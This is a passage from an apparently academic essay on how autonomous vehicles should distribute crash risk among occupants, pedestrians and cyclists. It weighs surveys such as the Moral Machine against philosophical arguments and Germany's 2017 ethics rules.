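A regulator who wants the least total harm picks A, which saves ten more lives a year than B. Every death counts the same, so the 40 lives saved in vehicles outweigh the ten extra deaths outside them. But this rule can punish people for being careful or well protected. In Goodall's example, a car programmed to do the least damage that has to hit one of two motorcyclists would always hit the one wearing a helmet.

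A regulator who insists that no group be made worse off has to reject A, because pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise from 30 to 40. B is allowed because it is safer for both groups. Koopman and Widen similarly list limiting risk transfer onto vulnerable people as a requirement separate from lower total risk. The rule's weakness is that its result depends on how the regulator defines the groups. If cyclists were 5 of the 30 deaths under human driving and 8 of the 25 under B, B would fail too. If the regulator divides people into enough groups, at least one will nearly always be worse off, and the region would be left with human drivers and 100 deaths.

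A regulator who gives priority to those most at risk can't identify them from death counts alone, because people spend different amounts of time in each kind of travel. Suppose people in the region travel for a billion hours a year, a tenth of them on foot or by bicycle. Human driving then causes 0.30 deaths per million hours outside vehicles and 0.08 inside them. A raises the first figure to 0.40 and B lowers it to 0.25, so the regulator picks B. A regulator who compared raw deaths would pick A, because the group with the most deaths loses 40 people under A (those outside vehicles) and 55 under B (those inside). With the same death counts, B has the lower hourly risk for the worst-off group as long as walking and cycling make up less than about 42% of travel time.

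A milder form of priority counts every death but gives extra weight to deaths outside vehicles. A results in 25 fewer deaths in vehicles than B, but 15 more outside them. B is therefore better only if a death on foot or bicycle counts for more than 25/15, or about 1.7, deaths in a vehicle.

Most people both ride and walk, so the same ratio can be used to identify whose interests are at stake. Someone who does an average share of the region's riding and of its walking and cycling is safest under A. B is safer than A for someone whose share of the walking and cycling is more than 1.7 times their share of the riding. A is worse than human driving only for people whose ratio is above four, such as a child who walks to school or an adult who can't afford a car. The case against A is made on behalf of these people, and it would disappear if everyone travelled in the same way.

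Engineers have already written similar rules into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a "Bayes" principle, which minimises average risk, and an equality principle, which penalises differences in risk between people. It also includes a maximin principle, after the philosopher John Rawls, which picks the path where the greatest possible harm is smallest, however unlikely that harm is. This differs from giving priority to those most at risk. Both A and B can kill a pedestrian, so a rule that considers only the worst possible harm might not distinguish them. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three principles in its "ethical" mode, while its "selfish" mode counts only the risk to the car itself. Each principle has its own weight in the ethical mode, so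 somebody still has to decide how much weight to give fairness.

### Surveys in which somebody is certain to die

Most research on what the public wants has used a more dramatic choice. That choice is adapted from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) adapted this for cars in six online surveys of Americans, each with 182 to 451 participants. In a typical scenario, an autonomous vehicle is about to kill several pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving and killing its passenger. In the first survey, 76% said that sacrificing one passenger was more moral than killing ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian.

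Respondents were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median was 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths and 59 if it did not. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people wanted others to have the self-sacrificing car but preferred a protective one for themselves. They worried that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could cause more deaths than it prevented by putting people off a safer technology.

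The participants were recruited online and paid, and in 2015 they were guessing about a product that nobody could buy yet. The finding also fits private cars better than driverless taxis. A taxi passenger doesn't choose the software and may never learn how it shares risk, although a well-publicised crash could change that.

In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues put similar dilemmas to people around the world. According to Krügel's summary, visitors to a website saw 13 illustrated scenarios of unavoidable crashes and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The researchers varied nine features, such as the number of victims, their ages, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and collected almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people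 over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster of mainly Latin American ones. Participants were volunteers who could take part as often as they liked, and the large sample can't remove the resulting bias.

A regulator cannot use either study to choose between A and B. Respondents knew exactly who would die, so they never had to weigh a small danger to many people against a larger danger to a few. Bonnefon and colleagues say that later work would have to deal with uncertainty. A real car has to act on estimates. In Goodall's example, it might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70% chance that this person will run into the road.

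The forced choice causes a separate problem. A Moral Machine participant who thought that a car should never select victims by age still had to click on one of the pictures, so researchers can't distinguish this objection from indifference or a mild preference in the data. Participants also couldn't ask for a compromise or a coin toss. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, studied people's attitudes to letting chance decide.

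Some philosophers think the dilemmas hardly ever happen. Krügel cites Davnall, who argues that emergency braking is always the best response, and Himmelreich, who points out that a car with enough control to determine whom it hits could probably avoid the crash. These objections don't apply to everyday risk sharing, because even a car with excellent brakes has to take some position in its lane.

### Replacing certain deaths with probabilities

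In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested whether people answer differently when death is only possible, using three studies with 1,011 Americans. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% wanted to sacrifice the one person for the five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still did. Support for diverting the trolley gradually fell as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, but it was still 49% when the chance was 80%.

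That last figure is about what the arithmetic predicts. If five people each have a 20% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as on the other track, so someone who cares only about expected harm has no reason to prefer either option. It is harder to explain why some people had already changed their minds at 50%, when diverting the trolley would still have saved 1.5 lives on average. They may have placed extra value on the chance that nobody would die.

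The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car passing between five road workers and one. The chance of an accident was never more than 1%. When the risk was equal on both sides, 90% of participants chose to endanger the single worker. Support for that choice fell as the danger to the five fell, almost exactly as it had with the trolley. On the narrow question of how numbers matter, people seem to judge risks much as they judge certain deaths, though critics had predicted a large difference. This makes the older surveys look somewhat more reliable.

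Krügel and Uhl (2024) also avoided the forced choice in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same title as the thesis. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let each person move it left or right in 99 small steps. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision. Moving the car closer to one side raised the chance of hitting the vehicle on that side, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

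On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers and towards the one with fewer. They accepted a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted line puts the car about 11 steps from the middle when it was empty and about 8 steps when respondents imagined sitting in it, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 92% correctly said that the middle was the safest place for their own car, so most people probably understood that they were taking a risk for others.

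Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when cars share out small risks. Their evidence is limited because they asked people where the car should drive, not whether they would buy it or ride in it. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents also approved of the sacrifice while imagining themselves in the car, and the dilemma appeared only when they were asked about buying one. The risk in the German study was also very small, and people find it easier to be generous when they give up little. A better test would be to ask the same people whether they would take a taxi that drove the way they had chosen.

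The newest survey, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), covers almost 11,000 people in eight countries and reports strikingly similar preferences in all of them. In each country, the vast majority balanced the probability of an accident against its severity, and the social dilemma again disappeared. Respondents in every country gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. The German study had found a slight preference for cyclists, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.088).

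If these answers reflect what people want, there is little sign that they would count a death on foot or bicycle as 1.7 deaths in a vehicle, as they would need to do to prefer B. But the German participants had no figures for how many people in each group human drivers kill. They may well object to A once they learn that it makes walking more dangerous than it was with human drivers. To find out, a regulator would have to show people the whole table, including the row for human driving.

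A further experiment in Krügel's thesis, with Uhl and Bryn Balcombe, suggests that people consider more than the number of deaths. They gave 1,138 Americans a choice between two risky manoeuvres. In some versions, a car that crashed during one of the manoeuvres would behave properly afterwards by stopping, calling the police and recording what had happened. This could not save anybody, because every crash was fatal, but it substantially changed people's choices. The experiment comes close to testing the fairness hypothesis, because the researchers changed something like accountability and kept the harm the same. However, it measured which manoeuvre people preferred, not whether they would accept the cars.

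### The role that a survey gives people

People's answers also depend on whom they imagine themselves to be. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first of seven studies, the car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. In the passenger's role, 32% of people chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23% in the pedestrian's role and 31% of observers.

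In the last study, run in a Danish laboratory, 128 people answered from all three viewpoints in turn. Those with time to think chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in 58% of decisions as passengers, 43% as pedestrians and 50% as observers. Because the same people answered in all three roles, the gap of 15 percentage points between passengers and pedestrians can't be due to different kinds of people in each role.

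Across the six online studies, observers answered much like passengers and differently from pedestrians. Frank and colleagues suspect this is because most of their participants often travelled by car. If so, a survey that gives people no role may still mostly capture the passenger's view. Officials could at least report the answers from each viewpoint separately, so that the views of a majority who drive aren't mistaken for neutral ones.

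Small details of the scenario also affected people's choices. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back roughly doubled the odds that people would sacrifice the pedestrian, although the passenger had no control of the car in either seat. Time pressure made people more likely to spare the pedestrian. In one study, people seemed more likely to spare a pedestrian who crossed at a red light than one who obeyed the rules. Frank and colleagues realised that participants might have thought the red light was for the car. When the researchers made the picture clearer, crossing on red multiplied the pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.6. A regulator who relied on the first picture would have wrongly concluded that people favour pedestrians who cross on red.

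Mentioning who wrote the software can also change people's answers to a survey. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a case about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it towards one. In three versions, the switch was operated by a repairman, a robot, or a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. In a fourth, people judged the engineers' decision to program the robot.

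| Who is being judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

In every version, most people favoured diverting the train, but support was 13 percentage points lower when they judged the engineers than when they judged a robot with no visible programmer. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The evidence for a difference between the engineers and the repairman is weaker (p = 0.058).

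Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but dislike turning it into a standing rule, or they may object to handing such decisions to machines at all. The first explanation would matter a great deal for road risk, because a company that sets lane positions is writing a standing rule. But a mine train that is certain to kill someone differs greatly from a car that leaves a cyclist slightly less room, and nobody has shown that the effect applies to both. A careful survey would describe the software as a company's decision in some versions and not mention the company in others.

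### The argument for sharing risk fairly

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether lawmakers should follow it. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the philosopher Berkey instead defends a principle by argument. The paper concerns hybrid traffic, in which autonomous and human-driven vehicles share the road. Berkey expects the first users of autonomous vehicles to be richer than average. If companies program the cars to put their occupants first, some of the danger will shift to poorer people in ordinary cars, and richer people will in effect be able to buy safety on the road.

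Berkey argues that companies should program the cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone who might be harmed, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. One such reason is that an unequal arrangement lowers the risk for everybody. Berkey also thinks that reducing total harm will generally justify some inequality, even if not everyone benefits. Pedestrians and cyclists may be owed more than an equal share of safety, because they put others in much less danger than people in vehicles do.

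In the main example, a bus on a cliff road has strayed into the path of an autonomous car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus will probably go over the edge with 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. This is a strong case against always protecting the occupant, but it doesn't show what fairness adds, because a regulator who cared only about total harm would reach the same conclusion. Berkey thinks fairness and minimising total harm will rarely conflict. On this view, minimising total harm will spread risk roughly evenly because people can't predict which side of a crash they will be on.

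Berkey's exception for total harm favours A, but the special claim of pedestrians and cyclists favours B. The two conflict here because some people walk much more than they ride. Berkey neither fully defends nor quantifies that special claim, so the principle rules out cars that systematically put their occupants first but doesn't determine which of these two designs the regulator should permit.

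The best objection to Berkey's principle is that cars that prioritize their own passengers could still make everyone safer than they are now. If poorer drivers gain a little and richer passengers gain a lot, it is hard to see who has a complaint. And if buyers refuse the fairer cars, as surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest they might, insisting on fairness would leave everyone with the dangers of human driving. Berkey agrees that unequal gains would be better than none, but denies that these are the only options. Companies could explain to buyers that the fairer car is still much safer for them than driving themselves.

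This reply works only if the explanation would persuade enough buyers. Suppose fair cars would save 40 lives a year if everyone used them, and self-protecting cars would save 35. Fair cars would then save more lives only if they attracted more than 87.5% (35/40) as many users, which means a drop of less than 12.5%. Bonnefon and colleagues' purchase figures suggest a much bigger drop, though the German slider experiment gives some reason for hope. The drop might be small for driverless taxis, since passengers don't choose the software.

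Berkey also accepts that the duty has a limit. No company may be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but once one company has done so, others are probably allowed to follow, because holding back would no longer change who gets hurt. Berkey doesn't expect many companies to resist selling such cars, and would prefer a law that bans this programming and requires cars to roughly minimise harm. The law would bind every company, so none would lose customers to a less scrupulous rival.

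## Deciding how much public judgement should count

Berkey would base the law on an argument about fairness. Krügel would rather survey the public, since people who use the roads should have a say in how risk is shared. The argument and the survey results will sometimes conflict, and an official who considers both then has to decide how much the survey should count.

Germany has already faced this choice. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published rules for automated driving. In unavoidable crashes, the rules forbid "any distinction based on personal features" such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A year later, the Moral Machine experiment reported a strong worldwide preference for sparing the young. The German parliament still put the ban into its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

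### Four views of what a survey can settle

The simplest view is that public judgement should decide. Everyone on the road bears the risk, moral philosophers disagree about how to share it, and in a democracy the people who live under a rule normally help choose it. Moral relativists have an extra reason to hold this view. They think the truth of a moral judgement depends on a group's beliefs and practices, which leaves fewer ways for a settled majority to be wrong.

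Hardly anybody defends this view without qualification. The Moral Machine's creators came close when they wrote that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they strayed too far from what the public wants, but they asked policymakers only to be aware of public preferences. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) also cites Bonnefon, one of the team, as denying that the idea was to decide by poll what cars ought to do.

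Referendums would put the view into practice most directly. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendums often give coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. Their example is healthcare, but the problem also applies to automated systems. An official couldn't tell from a vote against driverless taxis whether people object to the danger, the lost jobs or the lack of compensation.

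Others, includingAulo and Kirchmair and Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, treat public judgement as evidence to weigh against moral theory. Their best argument is that nearly all moral theories rest partly on intuitions about particular cases. If officials ignore the public's intuitions, they rely instead on those of a few philosophers, whose backgrounds may be highly unusual. A judgement that people share across cultures and that survives a check for bias gives some support to the principles that agree with it, though further argument can still overturn the judgement.

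Another possible view is that public judgement limits how officials introduce a rule but not what it should require. Slotkin comes closest to this. On this view, a sound safety standard doesn't become unsound because people dislike it, though it may fail in practice if they resist it. Slotkin compares the problem to healthcare, which spent 30 years learning to manage the gap between being safe and feeling safe, and treats these as separate problems that need separate work. Distrust would then be a reason to explain the cars better or introduce them more slowly, but not to change the standard they must meet.

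Finally, some philosophers give public preferences no moral authority at all. John Harris, the most outspoken, calls the Moral Machine useless. Peter Singer doubts not only surveys but moral intuitions in general, which he thinks probably come from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped groups to survive. The best argument for this view is that a moral claim needs reasons, and the number of people who believe it isn't a reason.

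### The case against counting preferences

Krügel's thesis summarises the main critics' separate arguments. Lundgren argues that a survey may turn up an ethically bad preference, such as a racist one, which a car shouldn't act on however many people share it. Anyone who uses the survey therefore needs a standard for rejecting some answers, and that standard can't come from the survey itself.

Public judgements can reflect prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine did not include choices between ethnic groups or nationalities. Smaller studies with similar dilemmas did include them, and found that many people favour their compatriots and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. Even in the Moral Machine, the preference for sparing people of high social status was as strong as the preference for sparing people who obey the law.

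A different complaint, made by Kochupillai, Lütge and Poszler and by Nyholm (2018) in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, is that most people who answer these surveys have little experience of autonomous vehicles. Their attitudes will probably change once they have some, so a rule that fits today's answers may not fit the public's views in ten years. The Dutch choice experiment by Huang and colleagues gives this some support, since reading a single forecast changed how people weighed deaths from software faults. Kochupillai and colleagues also doubt that we can learn much about real situations from gut reactions to artificial stories.

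Nyholm adds that a survey collects preferences between options, whereas ethics requires producing and assessing arguments for each option. Harris makes the same point more bluntly, comparing the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. Harris thinks public morality develops slowly from history, literature and personal experience, and that quick clicks on a website aren't part of it.

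Harris also argues that it is naive to settle in advance, through software, which innocent road users will die, when the law takes such care over a single life. In an English case of 1884, two shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges for killing and eating their cabin boy, even though they did it to survive. More than a century later, English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that this would kill the weaker one, but only after a long and complicated legal process.

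Paulo and colleagues reply that laws can change, and that in a democracy the public's preferences may properly influence the change as long as it respects constitutional rights. They also think the two cases are poor models, because both concerned particular people in an emergency that had already begun, while a regulator writes a general rule for situations that a large fleet will probably encounter. Declining to write the rule doesn't save anyone, because the cars will still do something in those situations.

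The complaint that the public is uninformed applies to experts as well. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes people less sensitive to the wording and order of moral questions. Engineers and ethicists know more about how the cars work, which is a good reason to inform people before asking them, but it doesn't show that experts have better moral judgement.

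Nyholm and Harris point out that counting how many people hold a view is not an argument for it. This defeats the claim that public judgement decides what is right, but it is a weaker objection to treating public judgement as evidence. When people reach the same view separately, defenders of a theory that contradicts it need to explain the disagreement. But agreement is much weaker evidence when everyone answered the same flawed question, because the question can lead even a million people to the same mistake.

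### Himmelreich's political question

In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that people make decisions about the rules for self-driving cars together, which is different from each person working out what they have reason to value. He thinks officials should neither deduce these rules from a moral theory nor expect social science to give them complete answers.

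One set of traffic rules has to bind everyone, but people disagree deeply about what those rules should protect, and reasonable people will go on disagreeing after they have heard all the arguments. Being convinced of a theory doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others, and majority support in a poll doesn't answer the minority's objections. A city therefore needs an arrangement that people can live under despite their disagreements. Himmelreich describes this as balancing competing interests in a way that works for everybody, both in everyday matters such as crosswalks and in the traffic system as a whole.

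*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) argues that the trolley approach makes a related mistake by working out what one driver should do and then making that the rule for every vehicle. A choice that is harmless when one driver makes it can have different effects when a million cars make it every day. Goodall's patent, with its small but constant push towards the smaller car, is an example.

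Of the two designs in the earlier example, Design A saves more lives in total but makes walking and cycling more dangerous than human drivers do. One resident cares only about the total, and another thinks nobody should become less safe for other people's benefit. Neither is likely to persuade the other, and a poll would only show which view has more support. An official who followed Himmelreich would look for terms both could accept, such as Design A with much lower speeds wherever many people walk.

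This describes an official's job better than either theory or polling does, but it doesn't settle whose objections should count. If everyone with an objection has a veto, the region keeps its human drivers. If only reasonable objections count, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, and that again requires moral theory. Savulescu and colleagues offer a partial solution by arguing that a law most people dislike can still be legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the people who wrote it.

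### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues also propose a procedure for combining surveys with theory, adapted from reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of moral reasoning. In that method, a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. The collective version uses the public's judgements instead of one person's.

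1. Gather judgements. Officials run large surveys and, where they can, ask small groups of citizens to discuss the issue in depth.
2. Filter out bias. They discard answers that depend on mood, wording or the order of the questions. They also check that the sample represents the population, and that people understood the question and had time to think.
3. Test what is left against theories. A panel of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and ordinary citizens asks which serious moral theories support each preference. The more theories support it, the more weight it gets, and the panel dismisses it if most reasonable theories reject it.
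4. Revise. The panel keeps, narrows or drops each preference and drafts a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

The revision is more limited than in Rawls's method, because the panel only needs a policy that people with different theories can support. It doesn't try to correct the theories or decide which of them is true.

The filter should also account for differences between what people say and what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of those who received the diagnosis did so. For driverless cars, they suggest small studies that use virtual reality or realistic decisions. Officials could then use the results to correct the larger surveys.

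Savulescu and colleagues get some clear results when they apply the procedure to the Moral Machine. They reject the preference for saving women over men because none of the three theories they consider (utilitarian, contractualist and Kantian) supports it. They keep the preference for saving more people because it has strong public support and fits two of the three theories. A strict Kantian view does not support it, since it gives each person an equal claim and might require a coin toss to decide between saving one person and saving five. In a separate study, only 2 of 109 people chose the coin toss.

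Age is more difficult. Utilitarians have a reason to spare the young, who have more life ahead of them. Contractualists in Rawls's tradition ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash, and such people would plausibly save the younger person too. But the same separate study, which asked people which of two infants to save when resources were scarce, suggests a limit. People chose the infant who would live longer if the difference was large, but mostly preferred a coin toss if it was small, such as 40 years against 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but not over a 20-year-old. This would require an exception to the German rule, and they present it as a matter for further deliberation.

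### What happens when people can refuse to choose

That exception depends on how well the filter worked. Savulescu and colleagues judged the Moral Machine data fairly robust because age, income, politics and other personal details made little difference to the answers, and because people answered similarly whether they saw pictures or read text. But participants had to pick a victim, which neither check addresses.

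Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this in 2020 by adding an option to treat both sides equally. Paulo and colleagues report that 96.1% of 2,352 people in Britain and the United States preferred to save children over elderly people when those were the only choices. With the third option available, 77.3% chose equal treatment and 22.2% still chose to save the children. The wording may have exaggerated the change, because the equal option was the only one that didn't mention killing, and people may have thought it saved everyone. A second study, of 843 Americans, corrected the wording, and 61.1% still chose equal treatment, while 38.8% chose to save the young.

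The Moral Machine team replied that they had offered over half a million participants the chance to adjust their results with sliders. Most did, but few moved the slider for age to the middle. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people didn't want to contradict the choices they had just made, which seems plausible. They also point out that "equal treatment" could mean either that the car ignores personal features and stays on course or that it chooses at random. People might like one and dislike the other.

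These results are more relevant to the German rule than the millions of earlier answers. If most people prefer not to choose by age when given that option, the public and the commission may disagree very little.

### Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker, and a reply

Paulo and Kirchmair develop their own version of the procedure in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They think a theory of justice should guide real people, so it has to take their beliefs into account. In their view, philosophers can help by formulating principles, showing what follows from them and criticising them, but shouldn't have the final say. They also think majorities shouldn't have the final say when they turn against an identifiable minority. The earlier chapter with Möck gives the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly.

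Paulo and Kirchmair's main addition is to use human rights as a tie-breaker. The public is divided on age, and so are the moral theories, since Kantians forbid distinguishing by age and utilitarians favour the young. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that cars should ignore age. This agrees with the German commission's position but conflicts with the exception considered by Savulescu and colleagues, who use nearly the same procedure.

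Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, largely supports the project but finds several gaps. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but the review is part of a doctorate and gives only Hölzer's own views. One gap is that Paulo and Kirchmair never explain how to balance public support against theoretical support, so the method may just add the two together. Savulescu and colleagues admit to a similar problem, since they have no set way to handle a popular preference that some theories support and others reject.

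Hölzer also doubts that human rights are an independent tie-breaker. Kantian ethics already forbids discrimination by personal features, so appealing to the right to equality may count the same reason twice. This objection is good if the right is supposed to supply a new moral reason, but weaker if it supplies legitimacy, because governments have formally agreed to human rights treaties and not to Kantian ethics. Even then, a right may only rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to adopt.

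Paulo and Kirchmair say that 81.6% of people in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted to save the larger group even when they could choose equality. They suggest that the preference for saving more people may be their book's most important finding. Hölzer read the study's supplement and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, and that 81.6% chose equality and 17.9% chose the larger group.

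Other evidence is mixed. According to the chapter, obeying the law was the only feature on which most people rejected equality, which fits Hölzer's reading. But in the first study, 60.0% chose the larger group and 39.7% chose equality. The corrected wording in the second study reduced support for equality on age, so it would be surprising if it had doubled support for equality on numbers. A regulator shouldn't rely on either version until someone has checked the raw data.

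Hölzer's most practical point is that current cars can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always tell how many people are ahead. Swerving also creates dangers the car can't fully predict. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default. He notes that United Nations rules for one type of automated system already allow a swerve only under strict conditions, including that it is at least as safe as braking.

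The same limits can produce unequal treatment that nobody chose. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and a detection system may do worse with groups that are rare in its training data. To find and fix such faults, engineers must label people by category and compare the results. A ban on choosing victims by age should therefore not stop a company from testing whether its cars detect children as reliably as adults.

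### The German rule under each view

| View of public judgement | Should cars be allowed to favour the young? |
|---|---|
| It decides | Yes, if the survey forces a choice. No, if people can choose equality, as most then do. |
| It is evidence to weigh against theory | Savulescu and colleagues: perhaps, when the age gap is large. Paulo and Kirchmair: no. |
| It limits only how officials introduce rules | Whatever the best argument supports. If that is the ban, officials should explain it to people who disagree. |
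| It has no moral authority | No for a Kantian, and probably yes for a utilitarian. |

None of the four views gives a definite answer by itself, because each also requires choosing a survey or a theory. For now, the ban looks like the better rule. It matches the answers people give when they can refuse to choose, and little is lost by ignoring age when cars can't reliably recognise it, though much better sensors would remove this second reason.

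The commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count than whether their age should. Its rules forbid trading victims off against one another or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, but they also state that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members couldn't agree on how these rules fit together, and the 2021 law doesn't specify whether a car may endanger one person to save several.

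Bonnefon thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. Public judgement has the best claim to influence the rules in those cases. Savulescu and colleagues likewise give it more weight when reasonable theories conflict than when they agree. But the best survey figure on this question is disputed.

### When objections delay a safer machine

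All of this takes time, and a consequentialist will object that people are dying in the meantime. The argument goes like this:

1. Human drivers kill more people each year than the machines would.
2. Each year of delay therefore costs lives that the machines would have saved.
3. Those deaths matter as much as the deaths that machines cause, even though nobody can say in advance who the victims will be.
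4. An objection about fairness can justify a delay only if dealing with it is worth those deaths.

The cost can be much larger than it looks at first. Suppose Design A would save 30 lives a year once it had replaced every human driver, and that this would take 20 years at a steady pace. Starting two years late pushes the whole process back by two years. The total cost is

lives lost = years of delay × yearly saving at full use = 2 × 30 = 60

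Only about three of those deaths would happen during the two years of delay, when few of the new cars would have been on the road anyway. The rest would come later, as the region reached each stage two years behind schedule, and by then hardly anyone would connect them with the delay.

In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the argument with a computer model. It compared allowing automated cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect, and found that waiting would usually lead to more deaths. RAND was projecting the effects of cars that didn't yet exist, but advocates can now point to Waymo's crash record. Slotkin thinks the public health benefit could eventually rival that of seat belts. In Reason, Stossel told Senator Sepulveda that banning the cars would kill more people than three notorious serial killers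 had.

The German commission also accepted part of this argument. Under another of its rules, introducing automated driving may be an ethical duty if it can reduce harm. Paulo and colleagues mention a legal counterpart, the European Court of Human Rights' holding that states must protect people from avoidable dangers.

The argument is strong against objections that delay deployment for years and make nobody better off. But its first premise still needs evidence for each machine, and even Waymo's record on deaths alone is too short to settle it. The total also doesn't show who would be worse off. Delaying Design A by two years would eventually lead to 80 more deaths inside vehicles, but 20 fewer among pedestrians and cyclists. Many demands for fairness don't require a delay anyway. A city can make insurance or independent crash investigations a condition of the permit and let the cars start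 on the same day.

### Backlash and justification

One reply accepts that lives are what matter and disputes the forecast. If officials force the cars on an unwilling public, a single bad crash may lead to a ban that costs more time than a consultation would have. Suppose that a consultation takes t years, a ban would last T years, and the consultation lowers the chance of a ban from q to r. Consulting people first then reduces the expected delay if

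(q − r) × T > t

To save time on average, a one-year consultation would have to lower the chance of a ten-year ban by more than ten percentage points. That may be possible, but these probabilities are guesses. Consultation could also make a ban more likely by giving opponents time to organise.

Krügel notes that Cruise lost its licence only two months after receiving full approval to carry paying passengers in San Francisco at all hours. But a serious crash caused that, and consultation would not have prevented it. The response to the San Francisco power cut that Slotkin describes is closer to a backlash without an injury. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night, but a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing because others stalled.

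The backlash reply treats the public's objections as an obstacle to manage, so it would no longer apply if the objectors were too few or too poor to get anything banned. A contractualist would say that those people are still owed a justification, because the company is putting them at risk for other people's benefit. Rayner and Cantor's question about consent matters just as much when nobody protests. Stossel asks why people shouldn't have the choice to ride in a robotaxi, which is a fair question about passengers, but pedestrians don't get to choose whether to share the street with one.

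How much this reply can justify depends on how the pedestrian's own risk changes. Under Design A, people who mostly walk become less safe, and a fall in the total gives them no reason of their own to accept the design. A short enough delay to fix it could be justified to everyone, including the drivers who would wait longer for a safer car. But if pedestrians face far less danger than before, as Waymo's figures suggest they do from its cars, the company can truthfully tell them that they are safer too. Their complaint about the risk is then weak, and a long delay on their behalf would mostly hurt them. They could still reasonably ask who will answer for the remaining crashes.

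## Predicting whom people will blame after a crash

After a driverless taxi hits someone, people will decide whose fault it was long before investigators have read the car's logs. An official has good reason to predict that judgment, because some of those people may later sit on a jury and others will press the city to withdraw the company's permit. People may also blame the wrong person, such as a passenger who only chose the destination.

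### Cause, blame and liability

A person or machine causes harm if the harm would not have happened without them. Investigators can often establish this from camera footage and logs. Blame is a moral judgement that someone did not act as they should have, so it depends on what they knew and could have prevented. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty.

In the invented crash, the taxi caused the pedestrian's injuries regardless of why it braked late, but who deserves blame depends on the reason. If rain interfered with a sensor and the company had already seen this happen in testing, the company deserves a lot of blame. If the pedestrian appeared so suddenly that no driver could have stopped, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but a strict liability rule would still make the company pay. People might also blame a passenger in the back seat, who did not cause the crash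 and would rarely be legally liable.

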